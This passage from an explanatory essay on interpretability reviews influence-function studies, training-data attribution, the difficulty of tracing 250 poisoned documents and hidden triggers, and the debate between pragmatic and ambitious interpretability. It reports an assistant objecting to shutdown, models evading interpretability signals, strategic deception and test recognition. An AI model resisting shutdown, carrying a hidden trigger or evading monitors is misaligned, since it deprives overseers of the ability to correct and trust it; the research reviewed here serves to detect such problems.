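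Influence also became less literal as models grew. In one response, the assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts merely shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer doesn't want its crew to leave and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The method also gives some indication of where in the network this influence occurs. It was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and in the middle layers for mathematics and programming.

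Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data, and they say they may have missed subtler memorisation. They also doubt that the scores match the effect of retraining a model without an example. The formula assumes small changes around the finished weights, so it can miss the formation of a new circuit.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested the method by training small GPT-2-style models on a full dataset and again without the sentences that showed a particular property, such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"). The researchers kept the test questions that only the fully trained model got right, which suggests the deleted sentences had mattered. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the deleted set.

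The share reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for reflexive pronouns, which a simple word-matching search found every time. For facts it was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned both of the things it connects, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Sentences that don't match may still be relevant, since "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model with "The boy hurt himself". Some facts also didn't depend much on the sentences that stated them. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy on facts well represented in Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

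So influence functions work well for famous quotations, where searching the training data for the text would also work, and less well for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes could lead to unfair compensation for rights holders or blame for the wrong people. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

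Poisoned documents are hard to find with influence functions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that influence functions may miss redundant examples, whose effect appears only when all of them are removed. The 250 documents are probably redundant in this way. Influence functions also need an output to start from. They might trace gibberish back to the poisoned documents, but only after somebody had found the trigger.

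### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Nanda's team and Gao disagree about how much of a network researchers should try to understand. Nanda's team uses practical tests called proxy tasks, which stand in for problems with future models. In one task, researchers have to find a goal that others have secretly trained into a model. Judged by these tests, an explanation needs to cover memorised examples only when the task depends on them.

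The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It reduced their reconstruction error but could not say what a lower error meant if it was still above zero. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarises Nanda's hope as catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. A phrase that appears in 250 documents could easily be in one of those gaps.

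Gao's goal is to understand networks fully, which would presumably include what they have memorised, although Gao's post doesn't discuss this. Gao concedes that full understanding has no rigorous definition, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available measures. Gao plans to make progress on weaker measures and keep tightening them. Gao's group trains new models with very few connections, in which about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as GPT-2 small's choice of name. But most randomly picked neurons and connections in these models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits, so the group is still far from explaining a whole model.

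The best pragmatic reply, from a commenter on Gao's post, is that no person can hold all the detail of a large network in mind. Looking up the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, because a perfect answer must also show that nothing elsewhere in the network would change it. If Gao would accept answers that are only more reliable, the commenter sees little reason to call the approach ambitious. Even those answers are hard to get, because networks often compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts.

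This is a good objection to complete understanding by a person, but it is weaker against ARC's plan, in which a program would handle the detail. It also limits what pragmatists can claim. If nobody can rule out hidden structure, they can't promise that a model has no hidden trigger, however many proxy tasks their methods have solved.

Gao's best argument against the pragmatists is that a method may stop working without warning if nobody knows why it works. Another commenter adds that using an interpretability signal to correct a model creates pressure for the model to evade that signal. Proxy tasks have a similar weakness, because researchers who plant a goal already know what to look for. A method that finds planted goals may still miss a goal the model learned from documents nobody noticed.

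Nanda's team accepts part of this, warning that a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. But the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, and it can point to problems where partial understanding has already helped, such as Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

The better approach depends on the claim. Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach to researchers who need safety measures soon, and the ambitious one to those who want to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. The ambitious approach has so far produced results mainly in small, controlled settings, so a developer can't yet use it to show that a commercial chatbot has no hidden trigger.
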